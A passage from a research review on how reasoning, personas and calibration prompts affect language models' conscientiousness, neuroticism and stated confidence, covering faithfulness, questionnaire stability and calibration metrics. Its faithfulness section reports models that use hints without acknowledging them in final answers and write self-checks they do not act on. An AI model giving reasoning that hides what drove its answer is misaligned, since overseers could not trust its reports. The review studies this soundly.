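Among the human facets, reasoning seems to help organization but harm the part of responsibility that involves doing exactly what someone asked. A single score for conscientiousness-like behaviour would average the two and might show no change. IFEval also leaves out a large part of careful work. Each prompt calls for a single reply, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would finish a job that takes hours.

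### Asking a reasoning model for steps

Explicitly asking for steps helps a reasoning model less and can lower its performance. Li and colleagues tested two small reasoning models trained on outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1, and the step-by-step prompt lowered their IFEval scores from 30.9 to 25.1 per cent and from 16.8 to 13.7 per cent. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites earlier research in which chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on a range of cognitive psychology tasks and lowered other models' performance less.

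Giving a model a larger reasoning budget is different from prompting it to reason step by step. The same guide describes two conversations in which ChatGPT-5 was asked to count references. In the first, it thought for less than five seconds and wrongly answered 77. In the second, it thought for about 400 seconds and got the right number. This is only an anecdote, but counting references is a dull, exact task where working carefully helps. The guide recommends telling models to "think hard" and giving them a larger budget.

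More thinking doesn't help with every dull task, though. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on operations on individual characters, such as recognizing palindromes. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking turned off. Gemma4-31B did equally well either way on tasks where it already scored close to perfect. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* found that letting a model write longer reasoning during training improved its mathematics but made it worse at following instructions.

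*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compares models with and without a thinking phase, using the same total number of tokens for each. The models usually did better when they skipped thinking and used the tokens for several attempts. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so a user would need a way to pick out the right one.

Turning thinking off may not remove the reasoning, although comparisons like these assume it does. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines how often models write some reasoning before the answer even when told not to. Its annotators checked 600 outputs from six models under several settings and found text before the answer in 402 of them. If the "off" condition still includes some reasoning, a comparison will underestimate the effect of reasoning, whether good or bad.

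### How often checking changes the answer

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, counted signs of careful reasoning in 15,282 responses from 15 small open models, including both reasoning and non-reasoning models. GPT-4o checked each response for signs such as planning, self-correction and expressions of doubt.

Reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55 per cent of responses, compared with 3 to 15 per cent for the other models. They expressed doubt in 25 to 85 per cent, compared with 4 to 28 per cent. On two of the three text benchmarks, both groups planned about equally often, in 87 to 91 per cent of responses for reasoning models and 84 to 92 per cent for the others. Because the other models already planned in most of these responses, asking them for steps could add little planning.

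When Qwen3-4B tried the same mathematics problems eight times in thinking mode, its accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher on the attempts in which it corrected itself. Its accuracy on these problems was no different when it expressed doubt, but across all the text tasks, responses that expressed doubt were right less often. If a grader mistook reasoning models' extra doubt for neuroticism, it would also rate them less favorably.

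These associations don't show that correcting a step caused the better answer. GPT-4o also had the correct answers when labelling, which could have made it more likely to find good reasoning in successful responses. Nyandwi and colleagues had human reviewers check 120 of the responses, and the reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of GPT-4o's labels for the main behaviours.

The value of self-correction also depended on the task. When a response to a mathematics problem contained at least one reasoning failure, reasoning models still reached the right answer 41 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for other models. On a logic benchmark, reasoning models recovered 11 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for other models.

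In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how reasoning models re-examine answers they have already reached. They analysed 3,427 responses from each of eight models to competition mathematics problems. More than 90 per cent of the re-examinations left the answer, or at least its correctness, unchanged, and for most models, fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. Re-examination used 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

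A careful person who checks correct work leaves it unchanged, so confirming a right answer isn't a failure. But the models re-examined their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would have been most useful.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Nyandwi and colleagues counted corrections anywhere in the response, while Kang and colleagues counted only changes made after a complete answer had appeared. A model may correct mistakes as it works but rarely change a finished answer. If so, a check-and-revise prompt, which asks the model to find fault with a finished draft, would be less likely to work.

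Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on examples with different amounts of re-examination. Models trained on examples with six candidate answers were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on examples cut off after the first answer. Nearly all the gain came from getting the first answer right more often, and later checking added only 0.3 points. The extra checks in the training examples seem to have made the models better at mathematics, but not much better at checking.

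*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked the probability a model gave to its answer during 1,704 late reasoning steps, which might have been genuine checks. The model never changed its answer, and the answer's probability barely moved in 90 per cent of the steps. The analysis covered only steps already suspected of being empty, so it can't show how common genuine checking is in other steps.

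### A coding agent with a cautious profile

*Personality-Driven AI Agents* (Garg, M and DeLaPena, 2026), from the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, is the closest thing to a study of conscientiousness in working agents. Fourteen professional developers tidied up code with three versions of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One version had no personality profile. The "Cautious Guardian" was very high in conscientiousness and fairly high in neuroticism, and the "Decision Builder" was more open, outgoing and calm. Each developer used all three versions, for a total of 42 completed tasks.

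A researcher counted behaviours in the transcripts, and the developers rated how thorough each agent seemed.

| Average | No profile | Cautious Guardian | Decision Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation steps | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.86 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 3.07 | 6.79 | 2.71 |
| Statements about risk | 2.21 | 5.64 | 2.71 |
| Thoroughness rating (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.21 | 3.86 |

The cautious agent clearly behaved differently, but the study didn't use chain-of-thought prompting. Garg and colleagues gave each profile written instructions. The cautious agent's instructions required "4-5 detailed steps" of validation and the Decision Builder's required two or three, so the counts largely show that the agent followed its instructions. The cautious agent also had to list its steps, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that it ran more checks.

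The cautious profile also raised conscientiousness and neuroticism together, and its specification included hedging and concern about unintended consequences, so the study can't separate the effects of validating more from those of worrying more. For both proposals to succeed, an agent would need to have five validation steps and few expressions of distress, a combination Garg and colleagues didn't test.

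The study also can't show that the cautious agent did better work, because all 42 tasks ended with code that passed its tests. Trust didn't differ significantly between the agents, although with 14 people only a large difference would have shown up. Three of the developers found the cautious agent's thoroughness excessive.

The developers rated the Decision Builder as more thorough than the agent with no profile, even though the Decision Builder offered slightly fewer validation steps. People's impressions of care evidently depend on more than the number of checks, so other researchers should be cautious about using thoroughness ratings to measure how much an agent checks.

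### Whether the written steps reflect the work

Readers can judge a model's care from its reasoning only if that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what influenced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a claim that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in those cases ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Young cites earlier acknowledgement rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

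In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers are also shorter and have less room for it. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer learns much less about how the model reached it.

The percentages depend on the method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for hints about a user's or expert's opinion, some of the classifiers barely agreed beyond chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model can mention a hint while comparing it with an answer it reached independently, so a mention doesn't prove that the hint influenced the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as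 a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, in which case there might be no single point where the model would naturally mention it.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models. The steps an ordinary chat model writes on request may therefore be a poorer guide to how it reached its answer than the steps a reasoning model writes.

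Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested individual steps without using hints. They slightly altered the numbers in one step and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered as well, then averaged the sizes of the two changes:

score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

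Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 in the first case and from 0.50 to 0.40 in the second. The changes are 0.30 and 0.10, so the step scores 0.20. Zhao and colleagues called a step decorative if it scored 0.005 or less, which means the answer hardly depended on it.

On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35 per cent of the steps from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60 per cent of those from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. Some of these were self-checks. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy mostly unchanged, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it, so the scores did identify steps that mattered.

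One explanation is that the problems were too easy to need written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning has little influence on easier tasks, and that when a prompt contains a cue to the answer, most steps add nothing, including those that mention the cue. But difficulty can't explain everything. When Zhao and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model harder competition problems, most of its steps still scored low, with only 6.4 per cent above 0.3.

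METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the main reply to the hint studies, also focuses on difficulty. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued that a model doesn't need to write about a hint it can understand at a glance. Its researchers took math problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added clues of varying difficulty. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation. They measured how well the model could work out each clue without writing out its reasoning, then checked what it wrote when it used the clue to solve the problem.

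Researchers examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning. There were only three runs in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps it took to work it out, and the researchers thought they might have mislabelled those. Another model, which read the reasoning without seeing the clue, correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that hadn't.

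METR used a looser definition of faithfulness to get the figure of three. Under that definition, a model counted as faithful if it showed the calculation, even if it said the calculation had come to it in a dream. Under the stricter definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even with hard clues. The researchers also acknowledged that the unusual prompt they used to get the models to rely on the clues might have made the models mention them more often. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds that even when a model needs its written reasoning, some of the computation behind the answer may not appear in the text.

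The looser definition is often enough for the first proposal. Someone who wants to know whether a model added up the invoices needs to see the sums, but has less need to know why it started with the largest invoice. The model probably uses the written sums to reach its answer when the task is hard, but on an easy task it may write "let me double-check that" without checking anything.

Zhao and colleagues also demonstrated a way to test whether a model uses a particular self-check. They took reasoning that contained a correct self-check and altered the numbers in the steps before it. In one example, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, and in another, it ignored the check and gave a wrong one. Running the same test on responses to each of the four kinds of prompt would show which kinds produce checks that the model uses.

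## How stable trait scores are under reasoning, rewording and long conversations

A technique that steers a trait should have much the same effect each time someone uses it. But step-by-step reasoning makes a model's answers to a personality questionnaire vary more from one run to the next. Readers could easily mistake this variation for evidence that reasoning makes a model less conscientious.

### Averages and variation

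A model asked the same conscientiousness question in five new conversations might answer 4 every time, or it might answer 3, 5, 4, 3 and 5. Both sets of answers average 4, so publishing only the average would hide the difference.

The standard deviation (SD) separates them by measuring how far the answers typically fall from their average:

SD = √(sum of squared distances from the average ÷ number of answers)

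The standard deviation (SD) of the first set is 0. In the second set, the distances from the mean are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1. Their squares add up to 4, so the SD is √(4/5), or about 0.89.

An intervention can change the average without changing the variation, or vice versa. A prompt that turned the second set into the first would make the model more consistent but no more conscientious, while one that turned every 4 into a 5 would raise the score without changing the consistency. Both proposals are mainly claims about averages.

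Consistency is still somewhat relevant to the traits, since people expect a conscientious worker to be reliable, and emotional volatility is a facet of neuroticism. But changes of tone within a single conversation are more like a changeable mood than variation between separate runs is. Each user sees only one run, so two runs that differ are more like two people than one moody person.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' scores fluctuated on retesting. It proposed treating a model's trait as a distribution instead of a fixed value, which would make any single score an incomplete description.

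### Reordering and rewording the questions

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in 29 models, using more than two million answers. Its test framework, PERSIST, combines the 44-item Big Five Inventory with a 27-item questionnaire on three antisocial traits. The open models ranged from 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

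In the main experiment, each model answered the questions one at a time in a single conversation, and the researchers repeated this with 250 random question orders. They set the temperature to 0 to minimize randomness, so almost all the variation had to come from the order. Order can matter because the earlier questions and answers stay in the model's input.

Larger models scored higher on conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism, sometimes beyond the usual human range. Their answers also varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 per question on the five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture needed for consistent behaviour.

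An SD of 0.3 is smaller than that conclusion implies. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 3 in the other has an SD of 0.3. That figure is for single questions, and the inventory's conscientiousness score averages nine of them. If the nine answers varied independently, the SD of the trait score would be 0.3 ÷ √9, or 0.1. But an early answer can influence all the later ones, so the true figure is probably between 0.1 and 0.3. Some results were much less stable, though. Reordering alone produced variation of up to 20 per cent of the scale's range, or 0.8 points.

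In the AAAI 2026 version of the paper, Tosato and colleagues add a reason to doubt that larger models are really steadier. Answers that average near the end of a scale have little room to vary. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers with an average of m can't have an SD above √((5 − m)(m − 1)), which is 2 when the average is 3 but only 0.87 when the average is 4.8.

The researchers also had a model write 100 paraphrases of each question. Rewording caused about as much variation as reordering in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, but significantly more in the four larger models. Larger size seems to reduce a model's sensitivity to order more than its sensitivity to wording.

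The small models answered much less consistently when the earlier questions stayed in the conversation than when each question was asked separately, but the four larger models answered more consistently. The conversation contained only questionnaire items, so this doesn't show how a long conversation about something else would affect the answers.

Tosato and colleagues tested whether answers vary so much because models struggle with questions written for people. They wrote new items about a model's work, such as "I double-check my responses for accuracy before finalizing", and the answers varied about as much as before.

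Two of the new items, "I express uncertainty frequently in my outputs" and "I project confidence even in ambiguous situations", would complicate a test of the second proposal. They appear among items about composure and strain, and a model that agreed with the first and rejected the second would presumably score higher on neuroticism, even if its doubt was warranted.

PERSIST also compared the ordinary assistant with four personas, each set by a written instruction. The table groups openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness as positive traits, and neuroticism and the three antisocial traits as negative ones.

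| Persona | Positive traits | Negative traits | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist monk | No reliable change | Lower | Lower |
| Teacher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Antisocial | Lower | Higher | No reliable change |
| Schizophrenia | Lower | Higher | Higher |

The antisocial persona shifted the averages without reliably changing the variation, so one can change without the other in real models as well as in arithmetic.

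### Why reasoning increased the variation

Tosato and colleagues compared Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models with and without reasoning, and ran GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Answers varied more with reasoning than without it, and more at higher effort.

Perplexity generally fell at the same time. In this study, the perplexity of an answer is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, so an answer with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means the model was surer of the number it wrote. The fall was significant for GPT-OSS and Qwen3 but not for DeepSeek. Perplexity couldn't be measured for the Claude models because they don't expose the necessary probabilities.

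A model can become surer of each answer but less consistent overall, as an invented example shows. The main experiment had given some reason to expect reasoning to make the answers more consistent, because lower perplexity went with less variation (a correlation of 0.465).

Suppose a model answering without reasoning gives the answer 4 a probability of 80 per cent, and 3 and 5 a probability of 10 per cent each. In half of its runs with reasoning, it writes that it always completes what users ask, which makes 5 almost certain. In the other half, it writes that it can lose track of long instructions, which makes 3 almost certain.

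| | Answers in 100 runs | Average | SD | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 10 threes, 80 fours, 10 fives | 4 | 0.45 | 3 |
| With reasoning | 50 threes, 50 fives | 4 | 1 | About 1 |

The variance, which is the square of the SD, splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance once the reasoning is fixed + variance between the conclusions of different reasoning

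In the example, the total is 0.2 + 0 without reasoning and roughly 0 + 1 with it. Perplexity measures only the first term, because the model calculates the probability of its answer after writing its reasoning, so differences in reasoning between runs are not included.

Tosato and colleagues similarly suggest that models reach different conclusions in different runs because they write different justifications. This is plausible, but they don't report analyzing the justifications.

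Some of the extra variation with reasoning may come from random sampling rather than greater sensitivity to question order. Reasoning models perform poorly at temperature 0, so the researchers used 0.6 both with and without reasoning. At that setting, a direct answer involves one random choice, while reasoning involves one at every word, and an unusual word near the start can change the rest of the reasoning. A further experiment could separate the two effects by repeating one fixed order many times at 0.6, then changing the order.

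The prompt was also an odd choice for testing reasoning, because it required a single-digit answer and included the instruction "Don't overthink it", which might have shortened the reasoning or changed its character.

### Whether reasoning changed the average

The example has an average of 4 in both conditions, so greater variation doesn't show that a trait score fell. But if a model always answers 5, the top of the scale, any variation must lower its average. Assistants tend to score near the top for conscientiousness and near the bottom for neuroticism, so noisier answers alone could make reasoning appear to lower conscientiousness and raise neuroticism slightly.

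The extended version of the PERSIST paper plots average trait scores with and without reasoning, but it doesn't give the averages as numbers or test whether they differ. PERSIST therefore doesn't show whether reasoning raises or lowers either score. Even a clear change would be a change in how models describe themselves, which Han and colleagues found to be a poor guide to behaviour.

That test would need many repetitions. If a trait score has an SD of 0.3 between runs, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error (its typical random error) of 0.3 × √(2/n). That is 0.13 with ten runs per condition and 0.03 with 250. A real change of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from random variation with ten runs but fairly clear with 250.

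### Places and life events

Rewording a question is supposed to preserve its meaning, but *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changed the situation and measured how far average trait scores moved. The researchers gave four models and two agent systems a short Big Five questionnaire with a maximum of 60 points per trait. They then repeated it after telling each one that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or going through one of six life events, such as marriage or unemployment.

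The largest changes came from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents that plan and use tools. Its conscientiousness score started in the high 40s and fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places. Unemployment and graduation lowered it by 16 to 18 points. AutoGen was running on GPT-4o-mini. When Yu and colleagues tested that model without the framework, its conscientiousness typically fell by only about 2 points across the places. The software around a model can evidently affect a trait score more than the situation does.

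AutoGen's scores were also highly repeatable. Yu and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from real differences rather than noise between repeats. For single tests, it was 0.93 at baseline and 0.91 in the new situations. AutoGen gave a much lower score in some situations, but it gave nearly the same low score each time. These figures are high partly because the researchers automatically reran any trial whose averaged results had a reliability of 0.8 or less.

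The drop is hard to interpret because of the prompt. It included the instruction "Immerse yourself fully in this situation", a suggestion that the place and event might influence the model's reactions, some of the model's earlier answers and a request to retake the test. A model that answers differently after this may just be acting out the situation. A better control would have included the earlier answers and the request to retake the test, but no new situation. The questionnaire also can't show whether AutoGen would do a real job less carefully, and trait effects can differ between giving advice and carrying out a task.

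The published results also contain discrepancies. According to the text, divorce lowered Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness by more than 12 points, but a table of standardized changes shows a small rise of 0.13. The paper concludes in one place that stressful situations impair reasoning and in another that they tend to improve it. The AutoGen result needs replication before anyone relies on its exact size.

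In the same study, Yu and colleagues tested whether a trait prompt keeps a model's scores stable when the context changes. They set GPT-4o-mini to low, medium or high neuroticism, which produced scores of about 14, 34 and 55, and then introduced the divorce. Scores rose by 6.2 points at the low setting and 3.6 at the medium setting, but fell by 2.7 at the high setting.

Yu and colleagues interpret this as high settings limiting change and low settings amplifying it. A simpler explanation is that the scale has limits, so low scores have more room to rise and high scores have more room to fall. Either way, a low average neuroticism score didn't make the model resistant to a stressful context. Even if calibration lowered neuroticism-like output on ordinary questions, researchers would still have to check how the model responded to hostile or distressed users.

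### Personas in long conversations

An instruction at the start of a conversation may lose its effect as the conversation goes on. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stable Personas* by measuring both self-description and behaviour. They told seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to act as people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD characteristics. ADHD isn't a Big Five trait, but the distractibility and disorganization typical of it are also signs of low conscientiousness.

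Each model talked for 18 turns with a partner that asked simple questions and gave no opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model completed an ADHD questionnaire about itself, and three language models rated the conversation so far on a matching form. Scores on both forms range from 0 to 36.

| Persona | Change in self-report, turns 6 to 18 | Change in observer rating, turns 6 to 18 |
|---|---|---|
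| High | +0.20 | −3.50 |
| Moderate | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| Low | +0.18 | +0.19 |

The models kept describing themselves the same way while their text showed less of the persona. The high persona faded most in GPT 5.1, by 5.5 points, and least in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 1.6. The persona also became less consistent, as the SD of the observer ratings rose from 2.49 to 3.87.

These ratings covered all the turns up to that point, including the early ones, where the persona was stronger. If the judges weighed every turn equally, the latest turns must have shown less of the persona than the ratings indicate.

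The three language models used as judges are a possible weakness. When five psychologists rated 20 short narratives from a separate experiment, their average ratings very closely matched the models'. But those narratives were single pieces of writing. In the long conversations, agreement among the models fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, so the later ratings are less certain. The decline in trait scores is still large enough to take seriously.

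The two measures may have diverged because the questionnaire asks directly about things the persona instruction describes. The instruction is still in the model's input at turn 18, so the model can use it to answer. A bland chat about a workday prompts the persona less directly, and the model's usual manner returns. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also found a gap in single-turn tests without a persona, where the models rated themselves at 14.7 on average and the judges rated their writing at 2.2.

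Self-reports can change within a conversation. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave models patient personas and a questionnaire about eating disorder symptoms. Scores were very similar from one conversation to another, and 30 per cent of question-condition combinations produced the same answer in all 50 runs. But the scores of four out of five models rose over nine neutral exchanges.

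### How scores can be both stable and unstable

*Stable Personas* and *Persistent Instability* report similar amounts of variation, despite their titles. In *Stable Personas*, self-report scores for the high ADHD persona had an SD of 2.59 points across separate conversations, which is 7 per cent of the 36-point range. The SD of 0.3 in *Persistent Instability*, on a scale from 1 to 5, is 7.5 per cent of the range. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is for a total over 12 questions and pools several models, while the second is for single questions.

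The studies reach different conclusions partly because they compare this variation with different things. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that the assigned persona accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in self-reports. But they had chosen personas that were far apart, with averages of 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. If the personas had been more alike, the same random variation between runs would have made up a much larger share of the variance. Tosato and colleagues compared the variation with an ideal in which the order of the questions makes no difference, so any variation falls short.

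A strong instruction also leaves less room for a model's answers to vary. A model told that it is very distractible has a clear answer to a question about distraction. An ordinary assistant has no such description, so the previous question or a chance word in its reasoning can influence its answer more. This would explain why the survey by Dong and colleagues lists some models with near-human stability and others that changed with small differences in the input.

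Asking a model to think step by step or to give calibrated confidence is a much weaker intervention than giving it a persona, so the effect on questionnaire scores is likely to be small compared with the ordinary variation between runs. If a user makes either request once and then chats for an hour, its effect on the model's writing could also fade, as the effect of the ADHD personas did. That risk may be lower for a reasoning model or a model trained to give calibrated confidence, because neither depends on an instruction at the start of the conversation. A researcher could test for fading by rating only the newest replies at turns 6, 12 and 18, once with the request made at the start and once with it repeated every turn.

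## How stated confidence is measured and corrected

The second proposal depends on calibration, but models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Researchers can narrow this gap by changing the prompt, collecting repeated answers or training the model further. A model can score very well on the usual measure of the gap even when its stated confidence is useless, so researchers need more than one measure to judge a correction.

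### Three measures of confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. A researcher sorts the answers into bins, such as 80 to 90 per cent and 90 to 100 per cent, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

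The formula uses only the size of each gap, so ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Researchers check this by subtracting accuracy from average confidence over the whole test. ECE is never smaller than the size of this difference, and it can be larger because overconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in another.

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence p, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

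Brier score = average of (p − c)²

Lower scores are better for both measures.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance.

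Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 70 of them are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points, so the ECE is 0.20. Each right answer adds 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.81, which gives a score of (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) ÷ 100, or 0.25. Restating every answer at 70 per cent lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) ÷ 100, or 0.21. The stated confidence is still the same for every answer, so it doesn't help a user tell which 30 are wrong.

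A more useful model might assign 90 per cent confidence to 60 of the answers and get 54 of them right, and assign 40 per cent to the other 40 and get 16 right. Its overall accuracy is the same as before, but its confidence now helps the user decide which answers to check.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 answers | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all 100 answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
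| 90% for 60 answers, 40% for the other 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Language models sometimes report the same confidence for every answer. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo did this on a logic task, reporting 100 each time although roughly a third of the answers were wrong.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, and 79 per cent of their answers were correct.

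That average hides large differences between the question sets. The table averages the published results of the 11 models, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% | +17 |
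| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |

Weighted by the number of questions, these figures average 81 per cent confidence and 72 per cent accuracy. The published figures of 88 and 79 per cent must come from a different weighting or selection, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is about nine points in both cases.

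People show this pattern too, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect. The models were slightly more confident on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, even though they did far worse on them. Michael and colleagues explain the effect by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. When questions get harder, confidence falls much less than accuracy, so the model ends up overconfident. When questions get easier, confidence rises less than accuracy, so the model ends up underconfident.

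How hard a test is depends on the model. GPT-4o got 36 per cent of the logic puzzles right, with a stated confidence of 86 per cent. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 97 per cent of the same puzzles right but was underconfident, with a stated confidence of 82 per cent.

LifeEval varies the difficulty of a prediction while keeping the task the same. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at death and states the chance that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the real chance. The models stated a 34.2 per cent chance of being within one year, when the real chance was 9.6 per cent, and an 80.5 per cent chance of being within 20 years, when the real chance was 92.0 per cent.

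Reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for other models. Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A language model acting as judge found strong signs of this in more than 70 per cent of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none in the responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still had an ECE of only 0.040, so memorization can't explain the whole advantage.

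On every set except HaluEval, the prompts asked the models to reason before answering. Step-by-step prompting therefore doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence, although the study didn't compare results with and without it.

Because of the hard-easy effect, calibration would raise a model's confidence mainly on easy questions. If removing needless doubt made the model sound calmer, it would do so mainly on those questions.

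### Asking for confidence before the answer

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier research in which no single way of prompting for confidence worked across models and datasets. Asking a model for its confidence before it answers has helped on hard questions. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls this method answer-free confidence estimation (AFCE).

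AFCE uses two separate prompts. The first shows the model ten questions and asks for a prediction, in words much like these:

> Read the ten questions below. Without answering them, estimate how many you could answer correctly, from 0 to 10.

The second prompt asks for the answers. If the model predicted it would get six of ten questions right and got five right, its confidence for that group was 60 per cent and its accuracy was 50 per cent.

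Xu and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on science questions at high school, college and expert level. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE was 48.5 points when it stated its confidence along with each answer and 16.1 points with AFCE. On expert-level physics, AFCE reduced it from 43.4 to 21.1. On easy subjects, AFCE increased ECE for some models. Llama 3 70B answered 90 per cent of the college biology questions correctly, and its ECE on them rose from 1.4 to 17.1 with AFCE. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can cause underconfidence on easier tasks.

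AFCE lowered GPT-4o's average ECE across the nine combinations of subject and level from 23.2 to 13.2 points, a fall of 43 per cent. The paper reports a 58.4 per cent fall, apparently because the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet are swapped in its table.

Some of GPT-4o's improvement came from asking for the number of correct answers instead of a separate confidence for each answer. When the model answered all ten questions and then estimated its score, its average ECE was 17.9, about halfway between the other two figures. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet more clearly support leaving out the answers. Its average ECE was 38.7 when it answered before estimating its score, and 13.8 with AFCE.

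The method also lowered confidence on open-ended questions. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 87 to 25 per cent, and with AFCE it got 36 per cent right. Xu and colleagues report an ECE of 6 points, which can't be right, since average confidence and accuracy are 11 points apart. An ECE of 11 points would still be a large improvement on the 56 they found with the ordinary prompt.

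The main drawback is that each prediction is a single count for ten questions. A prediction of six correct answers doesn't show which four are likely to be wrong, so it is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, listed four possible answers in the prompt, one right and three wrong. GPT-4o's ECE on SimpleQA fell from 0.450 to 0.037, but its accuracy also rose from 35 to 73 per cent because the right answer was on the list. That rise could account for nearly all the improvement in ECE. On easier trivia, ECE rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. The method is poorly suited to everyday use because an ordinary user has no list guaranteed to contain the answer.

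### Presenting the answer as the user's

Models tend to be more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from a user. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, turned this into a correction. They placed the answer in the user's message and then asked for confidence in it. A user could do the same by starting a new conversation with a prompt like this:

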